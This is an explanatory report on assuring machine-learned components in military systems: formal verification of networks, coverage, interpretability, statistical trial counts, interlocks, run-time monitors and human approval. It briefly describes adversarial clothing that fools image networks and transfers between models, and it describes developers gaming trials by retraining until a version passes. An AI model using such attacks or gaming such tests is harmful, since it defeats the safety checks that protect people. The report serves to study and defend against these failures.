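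Small decision trees are readable too. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the obstacle closer than 40 metres?", and each path through them leads to an answer. Salay and Czarnecki noted that MC/DC applies directly to decision trees because the questions work like the decisions in ordinary code.

Size can make these models unreadable too. A decision tree that is five yes-or-no questions deep has up to 32 paths, which one person can check. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million. A linear model with thousands of inputs is also hard to understand, especially if the inputs are calculated values with no simple meaning.

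One of the models in Nagy and Sivapragasam's fictional system may be small enough to read. Their mission planner uses naive Bayes to sort situations into five classes according to 17 attributes. It combines the probabilities of the individual attributes, which it assumes are independent within each class. If every attribute were a yes or no, the model would consist of about 90 probabilities, such as how often a given attribute is "yes" in a given class. A computer could test all 131,072 possible inputs in seconds. If each attribute had ten possible values, there would be 10^17 inputs, and testing them at a million a second would take about 3,000 years. Their statement that even small systems are almost impossible to test exhaustively is therefore true of only some small systems.

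Ordinary software can also keep its behaviour in data. A handwritten program might look up the brake pressure in a table with a million entries. Reading that program would reveal little about the pressures, just as reading the program that runs a neural network reveals little about the network's answers. But a computer can check every entry in the table if engineers have a formula for the correct pressure, and they have no such formula for recognising a person.

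The important questions, then, are whether people can understand the model and whether they have a specification to compare it with. The label "machine learning" is only a rough guide to the answers. It is still a useful warning, because developers tend to choose machine learning when they cannot write the rules themselves. Linear models also perform poorly on complex problems, according to Delseny and colleagues, so developers cannot simply replace an image network with one.

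Salay and Czarnecki proposed two rules for car makers that would also help here. The first is to write an ordinary program whenever engineers can fully specify a safety requirement. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" could have one, and it covers pedestrians too. This stricter requirement is enough if the vehicle only needs to avoid hitting anything, but not if it cannot avoid a collision and has to choose between a person and a bush.

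The second rule is to choose the most readable type of model that can do the job, and to justify any less readable choice. Even without a specification, reviewers who can follow a model's logic can notice errors in it, because they already know, for example, what a pedestrian looks like.

### Would AI code reviewers solve the problem?

AI tools can now write and review large amounts of software, which raises the question of whether they could do the analysis that people cannot. According to the National Academies, by March 2025 these tools could examine code for defects and security weaknesses, write tests and help find the cause of a failure. The best system completed 64.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of software engineering problems.

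That score is now out of date, and the benchmark has proved unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that AI models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the benchmark. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The benchmark also measures whether a system can complete programming tasks, not whether it can judge the safety of weapon software. It is therefore weak evidence for how well AI tools would perform a code-level safety analysis.

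Even a tool that never missed an error in code of any size would find no difference between the two versions of the launcher network, because their code is identical. The program that runs an image network is also short enough for people to review without help, so a tool that can read millions of lines adds little.

Such a tool could be very useful for the rest of the system, because the truck has ordinary software for its brakes, sensors and communications, and inspection by people is slow and expensive. The tool could also check the training code and the nine questions that have real answers. The National Academies found that assurance practices for human-written software also apply to software with machine learning. Their doubts about reading a model's code don't contradict this, because most systems that contain a model also contain a lot of ordinary software.

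A developer could give an AI tool the weights as well as the code. If someone had specified that the launcher must not fire with both tubes selected, the tool would quickly find that the second version of the launcher network allows it. For a network that detects people, the tool would have to work out what millions of weights do together and then compare the result with a definition of a person, but nobody has written such a definition.

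## What can be checked in a trained model instead of its code

Engineers can learn a lot about a trained model without reading it. They can prove that its answers stay within set limits, measure how much of it their tests exercise, look for the features it responds to, or count its mistakes over many trials. These methods need different inputs and leave different gaps:

| Method | What engineers need | What they get | How far it scales | What remains unproved |
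|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The weights, a range of inputs and a rule for the output | A proof, or an input that breaks the rule | Small networks, or narrow ranges of input for large ones | Anything outside the range or missing from the rule |
| Neuron coverage | The weights and a set of tests | The share of the network that the tests exercised | Large networks | That the network is right about anything else |
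| Interpretability | The weights and example inputs | A partial explanation of some answers | Fragments of a large network | That the explanation is complete |
| Statistical testing | Many representative trials with known answers | An upper limit on the failure rate | Any model, but rare failures need a huge number of trials | Performance in other conditions |

### How a proof about a network works

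The launcher network, which should allow firing only for a single selected tube, is small enough to show how a proof works. Its formulas are:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

Suppose the two signals are voltages that can take any value from 0 to 1, and the launcher can fire if the output is above 0.5. One safety requirement is that it must not fire when both signals are 0.8 or higher. Testers cannot try every pair of voltages, because there are infinitely many.

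A short proof covers them all. Call the sum of the signals s, which lies between 1.6 and 2. Both h1 and h2 are then positive, so h1 = s and h2 = s − 1, and:

output = s − 2 × (s − 1) = 2 − s

The output therefore lies between 0 and 0.4, and the launcher cannot fire. In the faulty version of the network, where the last weight is 1 instead of 2, the output is s − (s − 1) = 1, so every input in the range is a counterexample to the requirement.

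Proofs get harder when a unit can be either on (positive) or off (zero) within the range. Suppose the engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any voltages. If s is at most 1, h2 is off and the output is s. If s is more than 1, h2 is on and the output is 2 − s. The output is at most 1 in both cases, but the proof has to check each one. A proof for a network with n such units can need up to 2^n cases, or about 10^90 for 300 units.

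*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to avoid most of these cases. The program expresses the network, the range of inputs and the opposite of the requirement as one set of mathematical conditions, then searches for values that satisfy them all. If none exist, the requirement holds for the whole range. During the search, the program lets some units temporarily break the rule that negative totals become zero, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an on case and an off case only when it has to.

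Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has 300 units, takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs an advisory that either the way is clear or the aircraft should turn. Earlier verification tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

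Researchers have proved, for example, that a collision-avoidance network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does if the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice.

These networks later became a standard test for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and that some checks never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, and three tools solved them all. Better algorithms and faster computers probably both contributed to the speedup.

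Of the 186 checks, 139 ended in a proof and 47 in a counterexample. Each counterexample gives engineers a specific input to investigate, which a code review of the same network would not. A counterexample is not necessarily dangerous, because the situation may never arise or the wrong advice may do no harm.

Each of these networks has about 13,000 weights, far too many for a person to understand by reading. Engineers could still prove properties of the networks because the inputs have physical meanings that the requirements can refer to. Formal verification can therefore work on an unreadable model, but it needs a specification.

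### How far the tools scale

The winner of the 2025 competition was α,β-CROWN, a tool developed by several universities. It calculates upper and lower limits for each unit, layer by layer, and divides the problem into cases when those limits are too loose to settle it. Kaulen and colleagues report these results for it:

| What the network does | Weights | Checks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
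|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Classifies small images, using a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Sorts small images into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Sorts small images into 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
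| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

How hard a network is to check depends on more than its size. The tool solved every check on VGG-16, the largest network, but some of those checks allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have a more complicated design and about 1/2,000 as many weights, and more than a third of their checks were unsolved after 100 seconds. The team that supplied the transformer checks had removed the easy ones, so the tool would probably do better on a random selection.

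The same tool won again in 2026, when thirteen tools took part. Vibecheck came second and PyRAT third (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

A verification tool can also be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues describe 50 checks in which every requirement was false because the designers had planted counterexamples that are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the requirements as proved, and CORA 18. A program office that relies on a proof should ask how the contractor checked the tool, or run a second tool that works differently.

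Rounding is another source of error, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that broke a requirement on one computer but not on another. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, which checks each counterexample in a fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on rounding.

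The processor in a military truck may also round differently from the computer that produced the proof. A safety margin reduces this problem. If the launcher fires when the model's output exceeds 0.5, a rounding error in the seventh decimal place could matter when the proven maximum is 0.4999999, but not when it is 0.4.

### Stability is not correctness

Nobody has a complete definition of a person to give to a verification tool, so engineers usually try to prove that an image network's answer for one photograph stays the same when each pixel changes slightly. The vision transformer checks allowed each colour value to change by 1/255 of its full range, which most people would not notice.

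Such a proof shows that the answer is stable, which is useful against an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image. It does not show that the answer is right, which depends on the label someone gave the original photograph. A network that answers "no person" to every image would be perfectly stable but useless. The two vision transformers in the competition classified only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, even though α,β-CROWN proved many of their answers stable.

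The proof also covers only images that are almost identical to the original. If each pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image can change by at most one grey level, one proof covers up to 3^784 images, or about 10^374. Covering all of the roughly 10^1888 possible images would take at least about 10^1514 proofs.

A person who turns around or steps into shadow changes the image far more than these proofs allow for. One set of checks in the 2025 competition covered real camera movement, but the example distance was a hundredth of a millimetre, which a truck travelling at 15 metres per second covers in less than a millionth of a second.

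Even small changes to an image can make some networks misclassify it. Another set of 45 checks tested networks that recognise traffic signs and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 43 checks and did not solve the other two.

Engineers can get closer to a useful requirement by adding a network that generates images. In one example described by Kaulen and colleagues, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance across a range of inputs. Three tools solved all 21 checks, proving that the requirement held in nine and finding counterexamples in the other 12.

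This method replaces thousands of pixels with five numbers and gives the tool a clear rule. But the proof applies only to pictures that the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover vehicles in fog if the generator never draws them.

Partial requirements can help too. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied the networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of its checks require the prediction to move in the direction an engineer would expect when a sensor reading changes, so the predicted life should fall when a part shows more wear. A network that fails such a check has an obvious fault, though passing does not establish that any prediction is accurate.

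A proof about a single answer may also be too narrow for a moving vehicle. Sasaki describes a separate competition that checks a network together with the system it controls. For the truck, the question would be whether it stops in time as the network gives successive answers and the brakes respond. This is closer to what a safety engineer needs to know, but the proof also depends on an accurate mathematical model of the truck and the road.

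### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage applies the idea behind MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure for index 1 software, to a network's units, or neurons. In the simplest version, a unit counts as covered if at least one test switches it on.

For the launcher network, this improves on ordinary code coverage because it requires a test that switches on h2. Such a test, for example (1, 1), reveals the faulty weight.

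But full neuron coverage can miss an obvious fault. The test (0, 0) switches both units off, and (1, 1) switches both on. The correct output is 0 each time, so a network whose last-layer weights were all zero would pass both tests, although it would never allow anyone to fire the launcher.

A closer imitation of MC/DC requires tests to show that each unit can change the outcome by itself. Three tests achieve this for the launcher:

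| Test | h1 | h2 | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Off | Off | 0 |
| (1, 0) | On | Off | 1 |
| (1, 1) | On | On | 0 |

Only h1 switches between the first two tests, and only h2 switches between the last two. The output changes each time. The three tests would reveal both the faulty weight and the network that never allows firing.

The method becomes much weaker in a large network. Two images could achieve simple coverage if one turns every unit on and the other turns every unit off, however many combinations of on and off are possible. The stricter version needs pairs of images between which one unit changes and the others stay the same. Such pairs may not exist, and any that do may look like random noise.

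Coverage also means something different for a neural network than for ordinary code. If no test of ordinary code makes the condition "radar reports an obstacle" true, testers know which part of the requirements they have missed. A single unit in an image network usually has no corresponding requirement. When no test activates the unit, testers can search for an image that does, but someone must still decide what the correct answer for that image is.

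A convincing experiment would plant known faults in many networks and compare test sets of the same size but different coverage. The sizes must match because a larger set usually has higher coverage and would find more faults anyway. If the sets with higher coverage found more faults, developers would have a reason to aim for higher coverage. A program office should ask for such results on networks similar to its own before giving a contractor credit for a coverage percentage.

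### What interpretability can add

Researchers use interpretability methods to try to explain how a network reaches its answers. A simple method marks the pixels that most influence an answer. With other methods, researchers look for groups of units that respond to a recognisable feature, such as a wheel, then change the values of those units to see whether the answer changes.

These methods do not yet make a large network readable. In 2025 the National Academies still described the workings of trained deep networks as often hard to comprehend. Delseny and colleagues, whose working group included Airbus and Thales, listed explainability, verifiability and robustness as separate items among seven main challenges for certifying machine learning. Explaining a network's answer does not establish that the network is verifiable or robust.

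Interpretability can still help engineers find faults. Suppose an interpretability method shows that a network for detecting people responds strongly to pavements, and that the detection rate falls from 98% to 80% when engineers edit 500 photographs to put the same people on grass. This would show that the network relies on the pavement, and the developers could add more varied scenes to the training data.

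If the method had marked only the people in those photographs, the engineers still could not conclude that the network has no such shortcuts, because it might use a different one in photographs they did not examine. Interpretability can therefore reveal unintended behaviour but cannot rule it out, which is what a safety engineer would most like to do for an index 1 function.

Explanations are also harder to check than counterexamples. An engineer can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but checking an explanation means using it to predict what the network will do with new images. For example, if the explanation is that the network recognises people by their legs, the network should miss people standing behind a low wall. An explanation deserves some weight as evidence if it has passed many such tests, but not if it is only a coloured picture that looks plausible.

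For now, interpretability is probably most useful in a safety program for deciding what to test. The tests then provide the evidence, which remains valid even if the explanation of the model that prompted them was wrong.

### How many successful trials are enough

In statistical testing, testers run the model in many situations, count the failures and calculate how high the failure rate could be, without examining the model's internals.

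Suppose the model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

To find a limit with 95% confidence, the testers look for the failure rate that would give the model only a 5% chance of passing every trial:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

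p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 3,000 trials has a failure rate below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials. Hegna's formula is the same calculation at 50% confidence.

A 95% confidence level means that a model whose true failure rate is above the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a particular model that passed is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

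Failures do not make the test worthless, but they increase the number of trials:

| Failures observed | 95% upper limit after n trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |

A developer can misuse this method by retraining and retesting the model after each failed test until a version passes. Suppose 14 versions each have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and each is tested on 3,000 new trials. The chance that at least one passes by luck is about even. The developer should therefore have to report every attempt.

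The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 3,000 images in 100 seconds, but they all show nearly the same scene. If 3,000 images come from 30 separate drives, a cautious analyst might count them as 30 trials. The upper limit is then about one in ten instead of one in 1,000.

Three million independent trials may be impractical. If a test truck met a new pedestrian every minute, day and night, the test would take 5.7 years, and an update to the model could force the testers to start again. Simulation is faster, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

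Fewer trials may be enough if the dangerous situation is rare. In truck design 1, where the model alone commands the brakes, there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that someone steps in front of the truck, and the brakes fail once in 100,000 uses. To bring the yearly probability of a death down to one in a million, the model must miss no more than four people in 100,000:

1/50 × (4/100,000 + 1/100,000) = 1 in a million

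Showing this would take about 75,000 successful trials, which is difficult but far more practical than 3 million.

### How current error rates compare

Many image networks make too many mistakes for such a test to succeed. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compared error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates that other safety standards allow. The best networks at the time ranked the right label first in somewhat less than 90% of cases. Even their top five choices omitted the right label more than once in 100 uses.

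IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels of reliability for equipment that people use only occasionally, from about one failure in ten uses to one in 10,000. The ImageNet networks would reach only the lowest level.

For equipment in constant use, the gap is much larger. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. Lohn calculated that a network would need to be right 99.999997% of the time to have less than one failure in 1,000 hours, one of the least demanding levels in aviation. By the 3/n rule, showing that accuracy would take more than 100 million successful trials.

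These comparisons are harsh because the ImageNet scores are from 2020 and choosing among many categories is harder than deciding whether an image contains a person. A truck also has several chances to detect someone. If it takes ten images a second and has 2.5 seconds to react, it gets 25 images, and missing the person in one of them need not cause a collision. But the extra images help less than independent chances would, because a network that misses someone in a dark coat in one image will often miss them in the next.

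Lohn concluded that AI had a reliability problem rather than a testing problem. A few hundred trials are enough to show that a network with a 5% error rate is too unreliable. Huge numbers of trials are necessary only when failures are already rare.

Lohn also considered treating AI like a human operator, who earns a licence by passing a test and gaining supervised experience. This seems natural for a model that replaces a driver, but 1,000 trucks that use the same model all have the same weakness, while human drivers differ and rarely all make the same mistake. But testers can study one model in much more depth than they could study 1,000 drivers.

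### When conditions change

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials represent the conditions in which people will use the model. Error rates can rise several times over when those conditions change:

| Task | Error rate in easier conditions | Error rate in other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising traffic signs | 3.6% on German signs | 11.8% on Belgian signs, 18.5% on Chinese signs |
| Transcribing speech | 5.2% of words in clear recordings of people reading | 22.9% of words with Indian accents, 21.6% in noisy recordings |

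The traffic sign figures come from Kaulen and colleagues. The developers trained the network on German signs and removed Belgian and Chinese signs that have no German equivalent. The errors therefore rose because familiar types of sign looked different, not because the types were new to the network.

The speech figures come from Deep Speech 2, a 2015 system whose results Lohn reproduces. People also got 22.2% of the words wrong in recordings with Indian accents, almost as many as the system, but only 11.8% in the noisy recordings. A drop in performance is therefore not always a weakness specific to machine learning.

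Lohn also tested five image networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. He altered the photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and blocked areas, at ten levels of severity each. Accuracy usually fell gradually instead of collapsing, so he argued that AI is less brittle than people often claim.

All five networks performed worse when many small areas of the image were blocked, as by falling snow, than when one large area covering the same share was blocked. The Inception network performed fairly well with noise but poorly with changes in brightness, while the VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks were fairly stable when the brightness changed. A good test result with one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that a network will handle another kind.

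Even a condition that makes up a small part of a model's use can dominate its failure rate. Suppose a model for detecting people passes 3,000 trials in clear weather, and its true error rate there is one in 1,000. In fog the rate is one in 20, and 10% of the truck's driving is in fog. The overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

This is almost six times the limit from the test, although the testers' arithmetic was correct. If 300 of the 3,000 trials had been in fog, about 15 of those would probably have failed, and the testers would have noticed the problem.

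Testers can run separate trials for each important condition, but ten conditions with 3,000 trials each would take 30,000 trials, and combinations such as fog at night would add more. Testers also have to think of the conditions in advance. Lohn suggested grouping situations by how far they are from the training data, from "near" to "very far", then estimating how often each group occurs and setting a required performance for it. The estimates would involve a lot of judgement, but other engineers could at least see and challenge them.

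In military use, an enemy can deliberately create conditions that make a network fail, for example by wearing clothing designed to fool it. The National Academies note that an input designed to fool one network often works on others that do a similar task, even if they were trained on different data. An enemy could therefore prepare an attack without having a copy of the truck's model. Trials with ordinary pedestrians, however many, would not measure how often the model fails under such an attack.

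### Whether error rates bring likelihood back

MIL-STD-882E leaves likelihood out of the criticality index because software failure rates are hard to estimate. Lohn quotes a similar warning from DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error as they do for random hardware failures.

Trained models seem to weaken this argument, because developers routinely measure their error rates. In one respect, a trained model's error rate is easier to measure than ordinary software's. Thousands of tests might miss a rare timing error such as the one in the weapon timer. An image network with a 5% error rate makes mistakes on many kinds of image, and a few hundred trials give a reasonable estimate of that rate.

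But the estimate depends on the test conditions as much as on the model. With the same weights, the traffic sign network had an error rate of 3.6% or 18.5% depending on the country. Moving a model to a new region or using it with a new camera may require a new estimate. The standard gives a similar reason for not relying on past records.

Leaving likelihood out of the index also makes practical sense, even if the estimates were perfect. A program cannot measure a reliable error rate until it has done much of the testing that the index requires. If an optimistic early estimate could lower the index, the program might skip the testing that would have shown the estimate was wrong.

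Measured error rates are more useful when engineers assess the risk of the whole mishap. If the model in truck design 1 had passed 3,000 independent and representative trials, the engineers could assume that it fails once in 1,000 uses instead of every time, which would lower the calculated risk from High to Serious.

The standard's rule on incomplete work limits how much successful trials help. If the code analysis for this index 1 model is incomplete, its recorded contribution to risk stays High after 3,000 successful trials, and more trials would not lower it.

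## Lowering the index by putting safeguards around the model

If engineers cannot analyse a trained model as thoroughly as index 1 requires, they can redesign the system to give the model less control. Nagy and Sivapragasam consider this the most effective approach until better methods of analysis exist. For any function that controls hardware and could cause a Catastrophic mishap, they recommend aiming for control category 3, which gives the function an index of 2 instead of 1.

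At index 2, the program no longer has to analyse the model's code. It still has to analyse the requirements, architecture and design. Design analysis may be as hard to define for a neural network as code analysis. But if the program cannot complete that work, it records a Serious risk instead of a High one, and an official at the level of program executive officer may accept that risk.

Nagy and Miller claimed that adding human involvement to a function lowers its criticality and removes the need for code analysis. This is true if the worst mishap is Critical. If it is Catastrophic, adding a single operator who can step in leaves the index at 1, so the code still needs analysis.

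Engineers can also lower the severity. If the two delivery robots' packages contained nothing hazardous and were worth $300,000 each, losing both would be a Marginal mishap. The network's index would then be 3 even if nothing could correct its mistakes.

### Whether the function needs a trained model

Nagy and Sivapragasam's first three recommendations are to identify functions that rely on approximated or sampled data, justify the use of machine learning, and justify autonomy. These recommendations match the three proposed new columns in the hazard worksheet and apply before engineers design any safeguards.

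To identify these functions, an engineer can ask whether another developer working under the same conditions could get different statistics. If so, the function relies on approximations. Developers who plan to use a deep network should also show that they have enough training data, or consider an older method such as logistic regression, which needs less.

To justify machine learning, developers should consider whether they could divide the task into smaller groups of cases that ordinary code can handle. Ordinary code with a distance sensor could probably do much of the robot's obstacle avoidance, which would leave the network mainly with recognising the recipient, which nobody can write rules for.

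If nothing can check an autonomous function, Nagy and Sivapragasam also ask what its expected success rate is and whether outsiders will review that rate and the training data. This information helps the official who accepts the risk, but it does not change the index.

### What category 3 requires of the delivery robot

To move the robot's network from category 1 to category 3, engineers need something else to complete its commands, and redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition. This is one possible design:

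| Hazardous condition | One mechanism | Another mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The network chooses a lookalike | A lock on the straps opens only if it reads a coded tag that the recipient wears | A remote operator asks for a password before approving the release |
| The robot offers the package before the network identifies anyone | The lock stays closed because no tag is in range | The operator has not approved the release |
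| The second robot arrives after the recipient has left | The lock stays closed because no tag is in range | A timer keeps the straps closed after the agreed delivery time |

The password matters because an operator who saw only the robot's video might mistake the same lookalike for the recipient. It also protects the package if a thief steals the tag.

Nagy and Miller describe a different design for the same robots, in which an operator supervises them through a screen. The operator can steer a robot manually, change who receives a package, verify the recipient visually, and cancel the delivery or abort the whole operation. The operator can also raise the predicted success rate required before a robot acts, or replace a machine-learned method with a traditional one.

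These seven controls probably count as only one mechanism, because a lost radio link or a frozen screen would disable all of them. One mechanism is enough for category 2 but not category 3. Nagy and Miller also acknowledged that a human check of the recipient may not be feasible in other systems, in which case the program may have to accept the risk.

They recommend interdependence analysis for finding such weaknesses. Analysts list each task in a table and rate how well the machine and the person can each perform it. They then check whether the person can see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. A task that can be completed in only one way is a single point of failure. The ratings are subjective, but filling in the table forces analysts to consider every task.

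### Interlocks

An interlock prevents an action until a specified condition is true. The lock on the robot's straps would work like this:

1. The network requests the release of the package.
2. The lock's own reader searches for a tag within two metres.
3. The lock compares the tag's code with the code for this delivery.
4. If the codes match and the operator has approved, the lock opens.
5. In all other cases, including a power failure, it stays closed.

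Suppose, as before, that a lookalike is present in one delivery in 20 and the network always chooses the lookalike, but the lock wrongly opens only once in 1,000 attempts. The probability of a wrong delivery is:

1/20 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 100,000

This lowers the mishap's probability from Probable to Remote, and the risk from High to Serious. If the operator also has to approve, and wrongly approves one time in ten, the probability falls to 5 in a million, which is still Remote, so the risk stays Serious. The operator's approval helps move the network to category 3 and an index of 2, but does not change the risk level.

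### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks a model's commands while the system operates and gives control to simpler software if a command is unsafe. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) introduced the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point where a person or ordinary software reviews a model's proposed action and can stop it.

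The guide's example is ASTM F3269-17, a standard for uncrewed aircraft with complex functions that engineers cannot fully verify. The standard describes a verified framework around the complex function, with a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions. In an aircraft steered by a neural network, the sequence might be:

1. The network issues a steering command.
2. The monitor calculates whether the aircraft could still recover if it obeyed.
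3. If it could, the command goes through.
4. If not, the monitor disconnects the network and a recovery function makes the aircraft climb.
5. The network regains control only when the aircraft is back within safe limits.

The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose the aircraft must stay at least 100 metres above the ground and is descending at 20 metres per second. The recovery function takes half a second to take over, then slows the descent by 5 metres per second every second. The height measurement may be wrong by 10 metres. The monitor must therefore act at a height of:

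100 + 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) + 10 = 160 metres

At twice the descent rate, the answer is 290 metres. An engineer can check this rule without knowing anything about the network's weights.

The monitor can also take over when it shouldn't. If it checks the height ten times a second and one reading in 10,000 is falsely low, it will interrupt the network 3.6 times an hour. Requiring two low readings in a row would reduce this to about once in 2,800 hours, if the errors are independent. The extra tenth of a second would mean losing another 2 metres of height at the lower descent rate. Requiring a second reading would not help if the sensor is stuck at the wrong height.

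A monitor is much easier to test than a network, because testers can feed the monitor dangerous commands instead of waiting for the network to make a mistake. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit on how often the recovery fails. If the tests cover every command the aircraft can carry out, they should remain valid when developers retrain the network.

A monitor is useful only if there is something safe to switch to. An aircraft can usually climb and a truck can usually stop, but a missile close to its target may have no safe alternative. The Department of Defense notes that whether a state is safe depends on what the system is doing. Armed weapons are unsafe during transport but acceptable during an attack.

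### Human approval

An operator can supervise a model either by approving each action before the system takes it or by vetoing actions the system would otherwise take. If the operator is distracted or the radio link fails, a system that requires approval will not act, but one that relies on a veto will.

The Army's Patriot air-defence system offers both. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years.

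Under MIL-STD-882E, giving a person a veto can support a claim to category 2. Requiring the person's approval also meets one of the two conditions for category 3. To meet the other, the function still needs redundant mechanisms in case the person approves something dangerous.

### The unmanned-systems precepts

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide contains 36 precepts, or safety principles: nine for managing a program, 12 for operating a system and 15 for designing one. Several support the use of safeguards around a model:

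| Precept | What it would mean for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Separate safety-significant software physically and functionally | The lock has its own processor |
| Minimise single failures and shared causes that create High or Serious risks | The lock and the operator do not depend on the same camera |
| Move to a preconfigured safe state after a safety-significant failure | The robot stops with the package strapped in |
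| Do not let newly learned behaviour affect safety until someone has validated it | The network cannot learn from deliveries and use the results immediately |
| Let the operator abort the mission, if appropriate and feasible | The operator can call the robot back |

MIL-STD-882E does not define "control entity", but the guide defines it as a human or software with authority to command and control the system. A program can therefore argue that a software monitor is a control entity, although the guide does not amend the standard.

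The precepts are recommendations. The department advises programs to document any departure from them and have the appropriate risk acceptance authority review its contribution to risk. The words "if appropriate and feasible" also allow a program to decide that an operator cannot abort the mission.

### The safeguard becomes the critical software

A safeguard against a fatal mishap is itself safety-critical, so its software needs its own hazard analysis, which should include any new dangers the safeguard creates. For example, a monitor that makes an aircraft climb unnecessarily could put it in the path of another aircraft.

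Grading the safeguard creates a potential loophole, because the category definitions do not clearly prevent engineers from counting two components as safeguards for each other. Suppose the engineers claim that the lock and the operator protect against errors by the network, and that the network and the operator protect against errors by the lock. Both the network and the lock would then be in category 3 with an index of 2, and nobody would have to analyse the code of either.

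A more cautious assessor would not count the network as a safeguard, because nobody has analysed it. The operator would then be the only protection if the lock opened for a lookalike. The lock would be in category 2 with an index of 1, and its software would need code analysis and MC/DC.

This is still much better than analysing the network. If the lock has 500 lines of code and four people together inspect 100 lines an hour, with an hour of preparation for each hour of inspection, the work takes 40 person-hours. They can also check the code against a complete requirement, which is that the lock opens only if the tag matches and the operator has approved. The Department of Defense recommends deterministic software for checkpoints because engineers can verify and validate it.

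### Whether a monitor can catch a misidentified target

The aircraft monitor works because height and speed are enough to identify the danger, whatever made the network steer towards the ground. Monitoring target recognition is harder because the danger depends on what the object is.

Nagy and Miller give the example of a weapon that has to distinguish a missile launcher from a church steeple and a hospital tower. Ordinary software could block an attack outside an approved area, near a listed hospital or on an object moving too fast to be a launcher. It would not stop an attack on an unlisted hospital inside the approved area, because that would require recognising hospitals.

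Engineers could add another trained model as a safeguard. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong at once 1% of the time. But if the additional model repeats half of the original model's errors, both are wrong at once 5% of the time. Models with similar training data may well share errors, and engineers cannot properly analyse either model's code.

Run-time monitors are therefore much more promising for preventing collisions and enforcing altitude limits and restricted areas than for catching mistaken identity. To catch mistaken identity, a program has to find independent information, such as the robot recipient's tag or a signal from a friendly aircraft, or rely on a person.

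### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The Patriot computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer used programmed rules, not a trained model. The board considered these rules, which covered many missiles from around the world, too broad for the known threat from Iraq.

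Several safeguards should have prevented the mistake. One was Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio signal to an aircraft and waits for the right reply. The inquiry shows how each safeguard failed:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure |
| Unencrypted IFF | The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes |
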